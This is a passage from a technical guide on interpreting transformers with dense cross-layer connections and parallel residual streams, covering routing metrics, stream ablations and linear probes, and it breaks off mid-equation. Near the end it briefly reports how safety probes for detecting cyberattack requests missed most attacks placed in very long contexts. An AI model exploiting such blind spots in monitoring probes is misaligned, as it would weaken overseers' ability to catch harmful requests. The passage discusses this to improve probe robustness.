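The four inputs can hold different information. Attention can copy information from a token's value mixture to other tokens even if it is absent from that token's residual mixture at that layer, so a probe on the residual mixture may miss it. Xiao and colleagues compared the inputs of adjacent layers in Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer, and found cosine similarities above 0.97 in the later layers. In their densely connected version of that model, the inputs stayed more distinct, particularly the value inputs. When they replaced one dense mixture at a time with an ordinary residual connection in the 405-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from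 10.77 to 10.89 for queries, 10.90 for keys, 11.05 for values and 11.14 for the residual. They conclude that the value input benefits most from dense connections, but in these results that is true only among the three attention inputs.

Xiao and colleagues released pre-trained models, including MUDDPythia at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. MUDDPythia follows Pythia's architecture and training settings apart from the new dense connections, so the two families are convenient for comparing how a probe or dictionary performs with and without them.

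### A softmax over depth: Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals drop the running sum. The model keeps each sublayer's output as a separate source, and each sublayer $l$ has a learned query vector $q_l$ that scores them:

$$u_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} a_{i,l}\,v_i, \qquad a_{i,l} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<l}\exp\!\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The query is the same for every token, so the weights vary by token only because the sources do. Normalising the sources before scoring prevents a source from getting a large weight just because its norm is large. The sum uses the unnormalised vectors, however, so a source with a small weight and a very large norm can still dominate $u_l$.

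Because each source helps to set its own weight, an edit to it has two effects. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, derives them for a small change $dv_i$. With $z_i$ for the score inside the exponential,

$$du_l = a_{i,l}\,dv_i + a_{i,l}\,(v_i - u_l)\,dz_i.$$

The first term is the edit scaled by the weight. The second is the change in routing, which moves the input towards the whole of $v_i$ if the edit raises its score. Both terms contain $a_{i,l}$, so if a reader gives a source almost no weight, a small edit to that source barely changes the reader's input. But a large edit that points along the query can raise the weight itself.

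Keeping every output is expensive in large models, so there is a block version. It groups consecutive sublayers into blocks and adds up the outputs within each. A sublayer in block $n$ receives

$$u_l = \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} a_{m,l}\,b_m + a_{n,l}\,p_l, \qquad b_m = \sum_{i \in \text{block } m} v_i,$$

where $b_0$ is the embedding and $p_l$ is the sum of what the current block has written so far. The first sublayer of a block has no such partial sum yet and reads only the finished blocks. Within a block, writes add up with weight one, as in an ordinary transformer. Later blocks then apply one weight to the whole sum.

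Large models use the block version. The Kimi team first tested it in a model with 48 billion parameters and nine blocks of six sublayers. Kimi then built K3 on Attention Residuals and announced it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* records that the weights came out on July 27, 2026. According to Su, K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks of about 23 sublayers, and each reader has at most nine sources. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version, with eight sublayers per block.

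### Several streams on top of the softmax

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, combine dense connections with parallel streams. The model stores one vector per source, as before. When a sublayer reads, the model expands each source into $m$ versions, by default four. One is the source itself. The others blend it with the same source at up to 3, 7 or 11 earlier tokens:

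$$v_{i,t}^{(r)} = \sum_{\delta=0}^{\kappa_r-1} c_{i,r,\delta} \odot v_{i,t-\delta}.$$

Here $t$ is the token, $\kappa_r$ is 4, 8 or 12, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, so each of the $d$ coordinates has its own learned blend. Each version then gets its own query and its own softmax over depth, and a read map like that of hyper-connections merges the results:

$$u_l = \sum_{r} h_{\text{pre},r}\,z_l^{(r)}, \qquad z_l^{(r)} = \sum_{i<l} a_{i,l}^{(r)}\,v_i^{(r)}.$$

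These streams exist only during a read. Nothing carries stream 2 from one layer to the next, so there is no persistent stream to steer or to follow through the model. The weight between a source and a reader is also no longer one number. A source reaches a reader at the same token multiplied by

$$\sum_r h_{\text{pre},r}\,a_{i,l}^{(r)}\,c_{i,r,0},$$

with $c_{i,0,0}$ a vector of ones, and this is a list of $d$ weights. A vector added to a source can therefore arrive pointing in a different direction, and part of it also reaches up to eleven later tokens without passing through the attention sublayers.

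The design performs well enough that developers may adopt it. Qin and colleagues report that 28-billion-parameter models using it average 52.4 points on twelve benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for Attention Residuals, 47.4 for mHC and 44.6 for an ordinary residual stream. Most of its gain over Attention Residuals seems to come from the blending across tokens. In a 10-billion-parameter model, removing the blending but keeping the four queries raised the loss from 1.847 to 1.862, close to the 1.867 of plain Attention Residuals.

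*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a simpler variant that runs several independent softmaxes for each reader without adding parameters. In this variant, too, one source can have several weights for the same reader.

### One source, two readers

Take a model with full Attention Residuals and look at four sources, $v_0$ to $v_3$, and two readers, sublayers 3 and 4. Let $s$ be a property of the text, +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Only source 2 holds it: along some direction, $v_2$ has the value $3s$ plus noise. The other sources have only noise in that direction. All the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The weights, made up for this example, are:

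| Reader | $v_0$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | not yet computed |
| Sublayer 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A probe on $v_2$ only has to check the sign along this direction. It is right unless the noise exceeds 3 in the wrong direction, so it is right 99.9% of the time. In the input to sublayer 3, the signal is only $0.01 \cdot 3s = 0.03s$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.70$. The same test is right 52% of the time, barely above chance. In the input to sublayer 4, the signal is $2.1s$ and the noise is about 0.72, so the test is right 99.8% of the time.

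If all weights equaled one, as in an ordinary transformer, both inputs would contain the full $3s$. The test would be right 96% of the time at sublayer 3 and 93% at sublayer 4, and only the extra noise from $v_3$ would cause the difference. A successful probe on the source would then at least show that every later sublayer had received the information. With dense connections, it shows only that the information is in the store, so one has to probe $u_3$ to find out whether sublayer 3 received it.

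A small weight rules out only a direct route from the earlier output to the later sublayer. Even with $a_{2,4}$ near zero, sublayer 4 could have read the property from $v_3$ if sublayer 3 had put a large weight on $v_2$ and copied the property into $v_3$.

Weights this uneven are plausible in trained models. Su measured the effective number of sources a reader uses, which equals $k$ when $k$ sources have equal weight. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the final read before the output effectively used about 19 of 49 sources in the full version and 3.6 of 9 in the block version. In the Kimi team's models, sublayers put most weight on the source just before them, and the embedding kept some weight throughout. Those patterns are averages over tokens, so a source with a low average weight may still matter a good deal for particular tokens.

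### The sites and their properties

The table compares the available sites on the four properties that make the ordinary layer output convenient. It describes Attention Residuals, except for the row on queries, keys and values, which describes MUDDFormer. The entries follow from the equations, as in the earlier table for parallel streams.

| Site | Complete | Writes arrive with weight one | Coordinates comparable across depth | Added vector persists |
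|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored source output, $v_i$ | No | It is a single write, before weighting | Yes | Yes, but reader $l$ receives it with weight $a_{i,l}$ |
| Mixed input of one sublayer, $u_l$ | Only for that sublayer's own input | No, weight $a_{i,l}$ | Yes, but each reader has a different blend | No |
| Query, key or value input | Only for that one use | No, and the weights differ between the three | Yes, with the same reservation | No |
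| Block sum, $b_m$ | No | Yes within the block, then one shared weight | Yes | Yes, but reader $l$ receives it with weight $a_{m,l}$ |

No single vector holds the full state, so transplanting that state from one run into another would require every stored source at every token. In K3, that is up to nine vectors of 7,168 numbers each, or 64,512 numbers per token, more than twice the size of the stacked streams in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

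Whether an edit persists now depends on where the model keeps the edited vector. A source stays in the store unchanged, so a vector added to it remains available up to the last layer. In Attention Residuals, the mixed input is discarded once the sublayer has used it, so an edit there survives only in that sublayer's output. In DenseFormer, the layer's own skip path carries the mixed input $u_l$ into $y_l$, so an edit to it persists. The same holds for MUDDFormer's residual mixture.

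Of the single residual stream's properties, dense cross-layer connections best preserve the comparability of coordinates, because each weight scales a whole vector, as with parallel streams. One can also rotate the axes freely, as in an ordinary transformer, provided the queries rotate with them. Su proves this under mild assumptions about the rest of the model, and rotating six trained models this way changed their logits by less than $10^{-12}$. Multi-Stream Attention Residuals don't allow free rotation, because their blends treat each coordinate separately.

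*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from the fact that a sublayer's output in an ordinary transformer equals the change in the hidden state, so subtracting successive states recovers it. With a softmax over depth, $u_{l+1} - u_l$ also includes every shift in the weights on older sources, so one has to record the sublayer's output $v_l$ directly.

Another option is to record whatever a layer returns as its hidden state. In the pseudocode for the block version in *Attention Residuals*, a layer returns the list of finished blocks and the current partial sum. The partial sum has the shape of an ordinary hidden state but contains only the current block's outputs so far. With eight sublayers per block, it includes two sublayer outputs after the block's first layer and eight after its fourth, then starts again in the next block. A sweep over layers that records this vector would confound depth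 with position in the block.

The finished block sum $b_m$ can also lack features that sublayers within the block use. If one sublayer writes $\delta$ and a later one in the same block writes $-\delta$, the two cancel, and no later block receives either. Sublayers between the two can still read $\delta$ from the partial sum. A probe on the first sublayer's output could therefore detect a feature that is absent from $b_m$.

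## Measuring which streams and depths a trained model uses

The equations of a multi-stream model determine which sites exist, but two models with identical equations can learn to use their streams quite differently. It is therefore worth checking which sites a trained model relies on before training a probe or building a steering vector. Most of the measurements below only require recording the streams and routing weights during ordinary forward passes. The others require changing the streams or routing weights and comparing the outputs.

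Zhao and colleagues give the most detailed account of a large model. They recorded DeepSeek-V4-Flash at the attention and feed-forward sublayers of all 43 layers (86 places) on 512 sequences of web text. Most of the formulas below are theirs.

### How many streams a sublayer reads and writes

For one token at one sublayer, divide each of the $n$ read weights by their sum. This gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to one, and the write weights can be treated the same way. Averaging the shares over the tokens of a sequence gives $\bar p_i$, and the effective stream count is

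$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar p_i^{\,2}}.$$

The effective number of streams is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is stream $i$'s share of the total weight. It equals 1 if one stream has all the weight and $n$ if all $n$ streams have equal weight. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give $1/0.54 \approx 1.85$. The same formula gives the effective number of sources in Attention Residuals, where the weights already sum to one.

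Because the averaging comes first, a count near 2 is ambiguous. Every token may split its weight 60 to 40 between the same two streams, or half the tokens may use only stream 1 and the other half only stream 2. Winner consistency separates these cases. It is the largest fraction of a sequence's $T$ tokens that give their highest weight to the same stream:

$$c = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,i = \arg\max_k p_{t,k}\,\big].$$

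The first case gives 1 and the second gives 0.5.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the effective count averaged 2.00 for reading and 1.78 for writing, and winner consistency averaged 0.87 and 0.91, respectively. A typical sublayer uses about two of the four streams, and mostly the same ones for every token. The most heavily used stream changes with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0–21, while stream 2 or 3 had it at 36 of the 42 in layers 22–42. The streams with the largest read and write weights differed at 33 of the 86 sublayers. A description of this model's dominant stream therefore needs to specify the layer, the sublayer and whether it refers to reading or writing.

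An effective count of two does not mean that two streams are enough. Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping only each token's $k$ largest weights, scaled up to preserve their sum, at every sublayer at once:

| Weights kept | Perplexity increase | Change in average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3, reading | 2.4% | −0.38 points |
| Top 3, writing | 2.7% | −0.05 points |
| Top 2, reading | 12.1% | −2.92 points |
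| Top 2, writing | 14.0% | −6.59 points |

The last average combines very different effects on individual tests. With two write weights per token, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.75% to 58.15%, while accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed (85.44% to 85.41%). A stream that seems unnecessary on general text may therefore be essential to the behaviour one wants to study.

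Routing shares also ignore the length of the streams. A stream of length 50 with a read weight of 0.1 adds more to the sublayer input than a stream of length 5 with a weight of 0.5. The read equation $u = \sum_i h_{\text{pre},i}\,x_i$ suggests a measure that takes this into account:

$$s_i = \frac{h_{\text{pre},i}\,(x_i \cdot u)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

These contributions sum to exactly one, and a negative value means that the stream pulls against the rest of the input.

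### How much the mixer exchanges

The mixer's deviation from the identity matrix $I$ is the average absolute difference between their entries:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|(H_{\text{res}})_{ij} - I_{ij}\big|.$$

$\delta$ is easier to interpret when converted to the average share that a stream takes from other streams, which is $n\delta/2$, or $2\delta$ with four streams. The division by 2 is needed because, in a doubly stochastic mixer, each row's off-diagonal weight equals the amount missing from its diagonal entry, so the sum counts that weight twice. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ averages 0.046 in layers 0–21 and 0.009 in layers 22–42, so a stream takes about 9% of its content from the others at each early sublayer and about 2% at each late one.

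If each late mixer spread its exchange of about two percent evenly over the other three streams, each sublayer would multiply the differences between streams by 0.976, leaving 0.36 of their original size after 42 sublayers. Just over half of a vector added to one stream at layer 22 would still be in that stream at the end. The same calculation for the 44 early sublayers leaves almost nothing of the original differences. Real mixers need not spread their exchange evenly, but multiplying the recorded matrices together shows how much each stream actually retains.

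The deviation has another weakness. *cmHC* (2026) shows that mixers can stay close to whichever permutation matrix they start from, not just the identity. A mixer that merely swaps two streams exchanges nothing, yet its $\delta$ is large. Dobrushin's coefficient, which the paper applies to products of mixers, avoids this problem:

$$\tau(H) = 1 - \min_{i<j}\sum_k \min(H_{ik}, H_{jk}).$$

The coefficient is 1 for any permutation and 0 when all rows are equal, meaning every stream ends up with the same blend. When *cmHC* altered the mixers so that each stream received at least 1% of every other stream, the coefficient of the product over all layers fell by about 0.5.

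To test whether the exchange between streams matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained model's mixers with identity matrices. Perplexity rose by 41.4% when they did this in layers 0–21, but by only 1.9% in layers 22–42. Fixing each early mixer at its average over tokens raised perplexity by 0.2%. The early mixers therefore matter, but hardly any of their measured benefit comes from adapting to each token.

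Removing a mixer from a trained model tests something different from training a model without one, and the first test is the relevant one for attaching a tool to an existing model. Xie and colleagues attributed the largest gain of the three maps to the mixer, but their preliminary ablation used unconstrained hyper-connections. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with fixed, uniform read and write weights. These models averaged 56.0 points on five benchmarks with unconstrained mixing but 52.5 with doubly stochastic mixing, about the same as an ordinary residual stream. Their models with identity mixing had already shown that learned reading and writing make up for the lack of a mixer if the model is trained that way from the start. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained with mixers, and its later layers depend on the streams that its early mixers produce.

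### How different the streams are

The average cosine over all pairs of streams shows whether they point in different directions:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

DeepSeek-V4-Flash starts at 1, because all streams are copies of the embedding. From layer 1 onward the average is 0.404, and it varies between 0.235 and 0.564 without a steady trend. Streams 1 and 2 are the most alike (0.560) and streams 0 and 3 the least (0.288). The two halves of the model compare as follows in Zhao and colleagues' measurements:

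| | Layers 0–21 | Layers 22–42 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective streams, reading | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Effective streams, writing | 1.47 | 2.10 |
| Winner consistency, writing | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Average cosine between streams | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Deviation of mixers from identity | 0.046 | 0.009 |
| Perplexity increase with identity mixers | 41.4% | 1.9% |

Streams don't always separate this early. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder, and trained it to find passages that answer a question. One part of the training objective rewarded matching words and the other rewarded matching meaning. When both parts used the average of all final streams, the streams stayed nearly identical throughout the network. When each part used its own streams, they separated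 only in the last layers. With four streams, the cosine similarity between final streams was about 0.26 for those with different objectives and 0.99 for those with the same one.

Along with this separation, the feed-forward sublayers in the last layers read more from the word-matching streams and wrote more to the meaning-matching streams, and the mixers moved closer to the identity. Retraining with identity mixers preserved the benefit of separate objectives (a gain of 0.013 in the ranking score, against 0.012 with learned mixers), so the benefit seems to come from how the sublayers read from and write to the streams. These results are from fine-tuned encoders with at most 28 layers, and language models trained from scratch may well separate their streams elsewhere.

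Agarwal and colleagues also tried linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one stream with the pattern in another. It stayed close to 1 even where the cosine fell to 0.26. Because CKA ignores rotations, two streams can score a perfect 1 while representing the same relations between inputs in different directions. A probe direction from one would then fail on the other. Cosine is the better guide to whether a direction might transfer, although it compares whole activations rather than the direction of any one concept.

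### Live and frozen routing

Similarity and routing weights describe the model's normal state. To find out what a stream is for, one has to change it. Suppose an intervention turns the streams $X$ into $X + \Delta$ and, with live routing, the read map from $h$ to $h'$. The sublayer input changes by

$$h'(X+\Delta) - hX = h\Delta + (h'-h)(X+\Delta).$$

The first term is the altered content arriving through the original weights. The second comes from the change in routing, which also affects content that the intervention did not change. Frozen routing keeps only the first term, so it tests whether later sublayers use the altered content. Live routing keeps both, so it tests what the model would do in actual use. Any difference between their results is the effect of the change in routing. The same reasoning applies to the write map and the mixer.

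The choice between frozen and live routing matters for ablation, which removes a component to measure the resulting damage. If four streams have equal length and two are set to zero, the joint normalisation in mHC's routing formulas enlarges the entries of the other two by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The routing weights can therefore shift even if they never depended on the missing streams, and under live routing this shift would account for part of the damage. Freezing the weights prevents this. A steering result under frozen routing is not enough, however, because the deployed model recomputes its weights.

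On ordinary text the weights seem fairly stable. Zhao and colleagues' result for averaged mixers suggests this, as does a test of write weights by Zhang and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model with identity mixing. They fed each sublayer's routing formula the streams from one to three sublayers earlier. On a scale from 0 to 2, the resulting write weights were off by 0.05 on average, while random weights were off by 0.41, so a few sublayers of writing barely change the write weights. A strong steering vector may change the streams much more, so this test does not show that freezing the weights is harmless during steering.

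### Ablation with rescue

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams on about 3.2 billion tokens. They then tested pairs of streams:

1. Run the model normally, storing all streams and routing weights.
2. Run it again with frozen routing, set streams $i$ and $j$ to zero at one layer, and measure the KL divergence between the original and the new next-token probabilities. Call it $D_{-i,-j}$.
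3. Restore stream $i$ from the stored run, leave $j$ at zero, and measure the divergence again. Call it $D_{+i,-j}$.
4. Compute the recovery, $1 - D_{+i,-j}/D_{-i,-j}$.

A recovery of 100% means that restoring stream $i$ alone repairs all the damage. Averaged over layers, the results were:

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
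| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 makes up for much of the loss of both, which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar representations by CKA, but they were not functionally interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 recovered 82.42% and restoring stream 1 only 66.56%. All three large gaps in the table involve stream 1, so the asymmetry may be due less to this particular pair than to stream 1, which contributes little whichever stream it is paired with.

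The evidence for redundancy is weaker than it looks. Once stream $i$ is restored, only stream $j$ is still zero, so $D_{+i,-j}$ is the damage from removing $j$ alone. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction and their effects add, removing both does four times the damage of removing one, so restoring either recovers 75%. The figures for streams 0 and 2 are close to this, so they could arise without redundancy. The 75% is only a rough benchmark, because setting two of four streams to zero is not a small change. A more direct test of interchangeability would overwrite stream 0 with the contents of stream 2 and measure how much the output changes.

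The result also depends on the text. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) added streams to OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary language model, and kept its original weights fixed. They removed one stream's routing at a time and measured how much this changed the correct answer's lead over a wrong one. The stream that mattered most differed between, for example, prompts about verb agreement and prompts about capital cities. An average over web text can hide such differences.

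### Is there one dominant stream?

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found a much more lopsided pattern than the one in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used nanoGPT to train language models of 0.12 and 0.36 billion parameters, mostly on about 1.3 billion tokens. In their main 12-layer model, one stream supplied most of the sublayers' input and received most of their output across nearly the whole depth. Its vectors also grew much longer than those of the other streams, and most of the features a crosscoder found were strongest in that stream.

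They suggest a feedback loop in which one of the initially identical streams gains a small advantage by chance and sublayers write to it more, so it grows longer, contributes more to later reads and receives more of the subsequent updates. To test whether the identical start causes the imbalance, they multiplied each coordinate of each stream's copy of the embedding by a separate learned scale, initially close to one. The streams' lengths became considerably less unequal, and perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.29 in the larger one. The initial symmetry is therefore at least part of the cause.

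The metric can't be the main reason DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no such stream, since both groups compared normalised read and write weights layer by layer. A difference in metrics does complicate the comparison with Peng and colleagues, who measured damage to the output. If one stream had dominated their model in that sense, restoring it would have recovered nearly everything and restoring any other almost nothing. The lowest recovery was 58%, so no stream dominated by that measure.

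The choice of mHC variant also probably doesn't explain the imbalance. Alimaskina and colleagues mostly used mHC-lite, which makes the mixer exactly doubly stochastic by building it as a weighted average of permutation matrices. They also found the imbalance in standard mHC models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams, where it was strongest with two streams and weaker, though still clear, with 16. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) likewise found mixers close to the identity in a 0.75-billion-parameter model with mHC, mHC-lite and a third variant. They suggest that the model mixes streams little because mixing would shrink the differences between them.

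Part of the change in dominant stream in DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be renumbering by mixers that swap streams. The reported deviations rule this out in layers 22–42, where even their sum over all attention sublayers is less than the 0.25 that a single swap would require. Early mixers are strong enough to swap streams, but we can't tell from the averages whether they do.

That leaves scale and training length, which are hard to separate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far larger than Alimaskina and colleagues' main models and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 25,000 times as many. When the team extended training to 5.2 billion tokens, the mixers moved away from the identity slowly and stayed close to it. This hints that small models with short training show an early stage of that movement, but 5.2 billion tokens is still a tiny fraction of 32 trillion. Scale and training length together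 are the most plausible explanation, though initialisation may also contribute. None of these studies varies one of these factors widely while holding the others fixed, so a result from a small model is a poor basis for choosing a stream in a large one.

### What to measure first

The measurements that take the least compute should come first because they narrow down where to run the more compute-intensive ones. The implications of each result for choosing a site are inferred from the equations and studies above and have not been tested.

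1. Record the mixers and multiply them together over the range of layers of interest. If the product is close to the identity, a stream number refers to the same stream throughout the range. If it is close to another permutation, renumber the streams accordingly. If the rows have become similar, a single stream is a poor site for anything that must persist, and the stream mean is safer. Check the column sums of the product too before relying on the mean.

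2. Compute the cosine between streams at each depth. Where it is close to 1, as in most layers of Agarwal and colleagues' encoders, the streams are nearly copies and the mean loses little. Where it is as low as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mean can miss information, and a probe should also get the full stack or the sublayer input.

3. Compute effective stream counts, winner consistency and the contributions $s_i$, separately for reading and writing. A low count with high consistency identifies a candidate stream for that sublayer. If different tokens favour different streams, the sublayer input is the better place to read, because it already combines the streams with each token's own weights. If the reading and writing winners differ, look for what a sublayer uses in the first and for what it has just added in the second.

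4. Remove streams singly and in pairs with frozen routing, using text that exhibits the behaviour in question. Four streams give ten combinations per sublayer, or 860 runs for all 86 sublayers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it makes sense to test only the depths where the earlier measurements change. Rescue requires no extra runs, since restoring one stream of a pair is the same as removing only the other. If a stream has large weights but its removal does little, choose a different one.

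5. Repeat the important interventions with live routing. If the results agree, one can treat the pathway between sublayers as linear when calculating where an edit will go. If they don't, the edit works partly by redirecting other content, and one should choose the site and the strength of any steering vector under live routing.

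## Reading information with linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe can take one of four inputs at any depth of a model with parallel streams: a single stream, the stream mean, the sublayer input, or all the streams stacked into one vector. Nobody has published a benchmark that compares these inputs on a multi-stream model, so for now the choice has to rest on the equations and on results from probing ordinary transformers.

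### Four inputs for a probe

A stacked probe has a separate weight vector for each of the $n$ streams:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot x_i + b.$$

The stacked probe becomes a single-stream probe if every $w_i$ but one is zero, and a probe on the stream mean if every $w_i$ equals $w/n$. With enough labelled data, it should therefore do at least as well as either.

A probe on the sublayer input is different, because its score is

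$$w \cdot u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\text{pre},i}\,(w \cdot x_i).$$

The stacked probe can match a probe $w$ on the sublayer input by setting $w_i = h_{\text{pre},i}\,w$, but only if the read weights are the same for every token, and in mHC they vary. Suppose that along some direction stream 1 holds $c$ and stream 2 holds $-c$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the token. Half the tokens have read weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half have 0.1 and 0.9, independently of $c$. The sublayer input is then $0.8c$ for the first half and $-0.8c$ for the second, and a probe on it can read the sign without error. A stacked probe can detect $c$, and may also detect which half a token belongs to, since the model computes the read weights from the streams. But the sign of the sublayer input depends on the product of $c$ and the token's half, and no linear classifier gets more than three of the four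 combinations right.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference is probably smaller than in this example, because most tokens in a sequence share the same top stream. For reading, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of tokens with the same top stream was lowest in the attention sublayers of layers 22–42, at 83%, and highest in the feed-forward sublayers of layers 0–21, at 91%. Late attention sublayers are therefore a good place to look for any advantage of the sublayer input over the stack. However, the sublayer input has only $d$ numbers, so it loses whatever the read map cancels or barely weights.

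For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stacked probe has 16,384 weights and each of the other three has 4,096. Even the larger probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. A stacked probe at one sublayer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take about 33,000 operations per token.

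Storing the training data is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, each token takes 33 kilobytes instead of 8. Storage can be a problem even with a single vector per token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training on contexts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

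There is also an option between the mean and the full stack, which nobody seems to have tested. A tied probe uses one direction for all streams and learns how much to weight each of them:

$$s = w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,x_i + b.$$

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the tied probe adds only four numbers to the 4,096 in $w$. It includes the single-stream and mean probes as special cases, and also the sublayer-input probe if the read weights are fixed. It will miss a property that different streams represent along different directions.

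### Streams of unequal length

Training a probe usually includes a penalty on the squared length of its weights, to discourage overfitting. When streams are stacked, this penalty makes the probe rely more on whichever stream has the largest activations. Suppose two streams carry the same signal $z$, but stream 1 is ten times as large, so $x_1 = 10z$ and $x_2 = z$. A probe that outputs $z$ needs $10w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the solution with the smallest penalty is $w_1 = 10/101$ and $w_2 = 1/101$. Stream 1 then supplies 99% of the score. Even if stream 2 had the cleaner copy of the signal, the penalty would still push the probe towards stream 1, because the same contribution from stream 2 adds 100 times as much to the penalty.

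We can detect this by computing how much $w_i \cdot x_i$ varies across examples for each stream. If the streams' shares of the score follow their vector lengths, the next test is to multiply a stream with short vectors by ten and refit the probe. A large change in the probe means that the streams' scale, and not just their content, helps determine which streams it reads from.

Dividing each stream by a constant before fitting fixes this. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) does this for layers, dividing each layer's activations by their root-mean-square length over 512 training examples. The same works for streams, with one constant $\kappa_i$ per stream. Subtracting the stream's average activation first, as the paper does for one of its probes, is better because a large fixed component would otherwise inflate $\kappa_i$ and shrink the part that varies. Normalising every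 token separately would also equalise the streams, but it would discard each stream's length, which may be informative.

Scaling also has a drawback, since it brings a short stream of mostly noise up to the same scale as the others. It's worth checking on validation data that scaling helps.

### More weights than examples

In $D$ dimensions, a linear classifier with an offset can fit any labelling of up to $D+1$ points in general position. With 10,000 examples, a stacked probe on DeepSeek-V4-Flash can therefore reach perfect training accuracy on random labels, while a probe on one stream almost never can.

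A large gap between training and held-out accuracy is a sign that the probe has memorised its training data. One can measure how much of the fit is memorisation with control labels, by giving each question a random label, applying it to all variants of that question, and refitting the probe with the same penalty and split. If training accuracy is as high as with the real labels, then high training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the property. Held-out accuracy on the control labels should be at chance. If it isn't, variants of the same question have probably ended up on both sides of the split.

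Even in an ordinary model with one residual stream, a probe can have more input dimensions than examples. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) stacks three token positions into an input of 10,752 numbers and has only 2,000 examples. It reduces the input to its 128 directions of greatest variance and keeps all examples built on the same question in the same fold. The reduction keeps only 52.7% of the variance at layer 22, so a property could lie in the part that is lost. When the input stacks several streams, each stream has to be scaled before the reduction, or the 128 directions will mostly describe the stream with the largest norm.

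*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many labels justify a larger input, again for token positions. The last token alone was best with 100 labels, but with 10,000, learned weights over the last few positions lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046. The crossover for streams may come at a different number of labels, but training a stacked probe on 100 labels is unlikely to be a good idea.

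Trying many sites is another way to overfit, since the best of many scores is partly luck. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), reporting the peak among 12 layers inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, compared with choosing the layer on other folds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 sublayers with seven possible probe inputs at each (four streams, their mean, the sublayer input and the stack), which gives 602 candidates.

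Even a properly measured held-out score applies only to data like the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks within very long contexts. Such a failure shows up only when the probe is tested on a held-out domain, such as a different prompt length or another kind of deception. One can then change the probe or add such data to training. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight, missed 87.88% of the long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.34% when its training data included long ones.

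### Decodable but unused information

A probe can also succeed on information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. In an ordinary transformer, every later sublayer receives the whole residual stream, so information goes unused only if the sublayers' weights filter it out. With parallel streams, information can also go unused because no later sublayer reads the stream that holds it.

One can check this from the routing weights. With frozen routing, content that the streams hold before sublayer $l$ reaches the input of a later sublayer $j$ with weights

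$$r_{l \to j} = h_{\text{pre},j}\,H_{\text{res},j-1} \cdots H_{\text{res},l},$$

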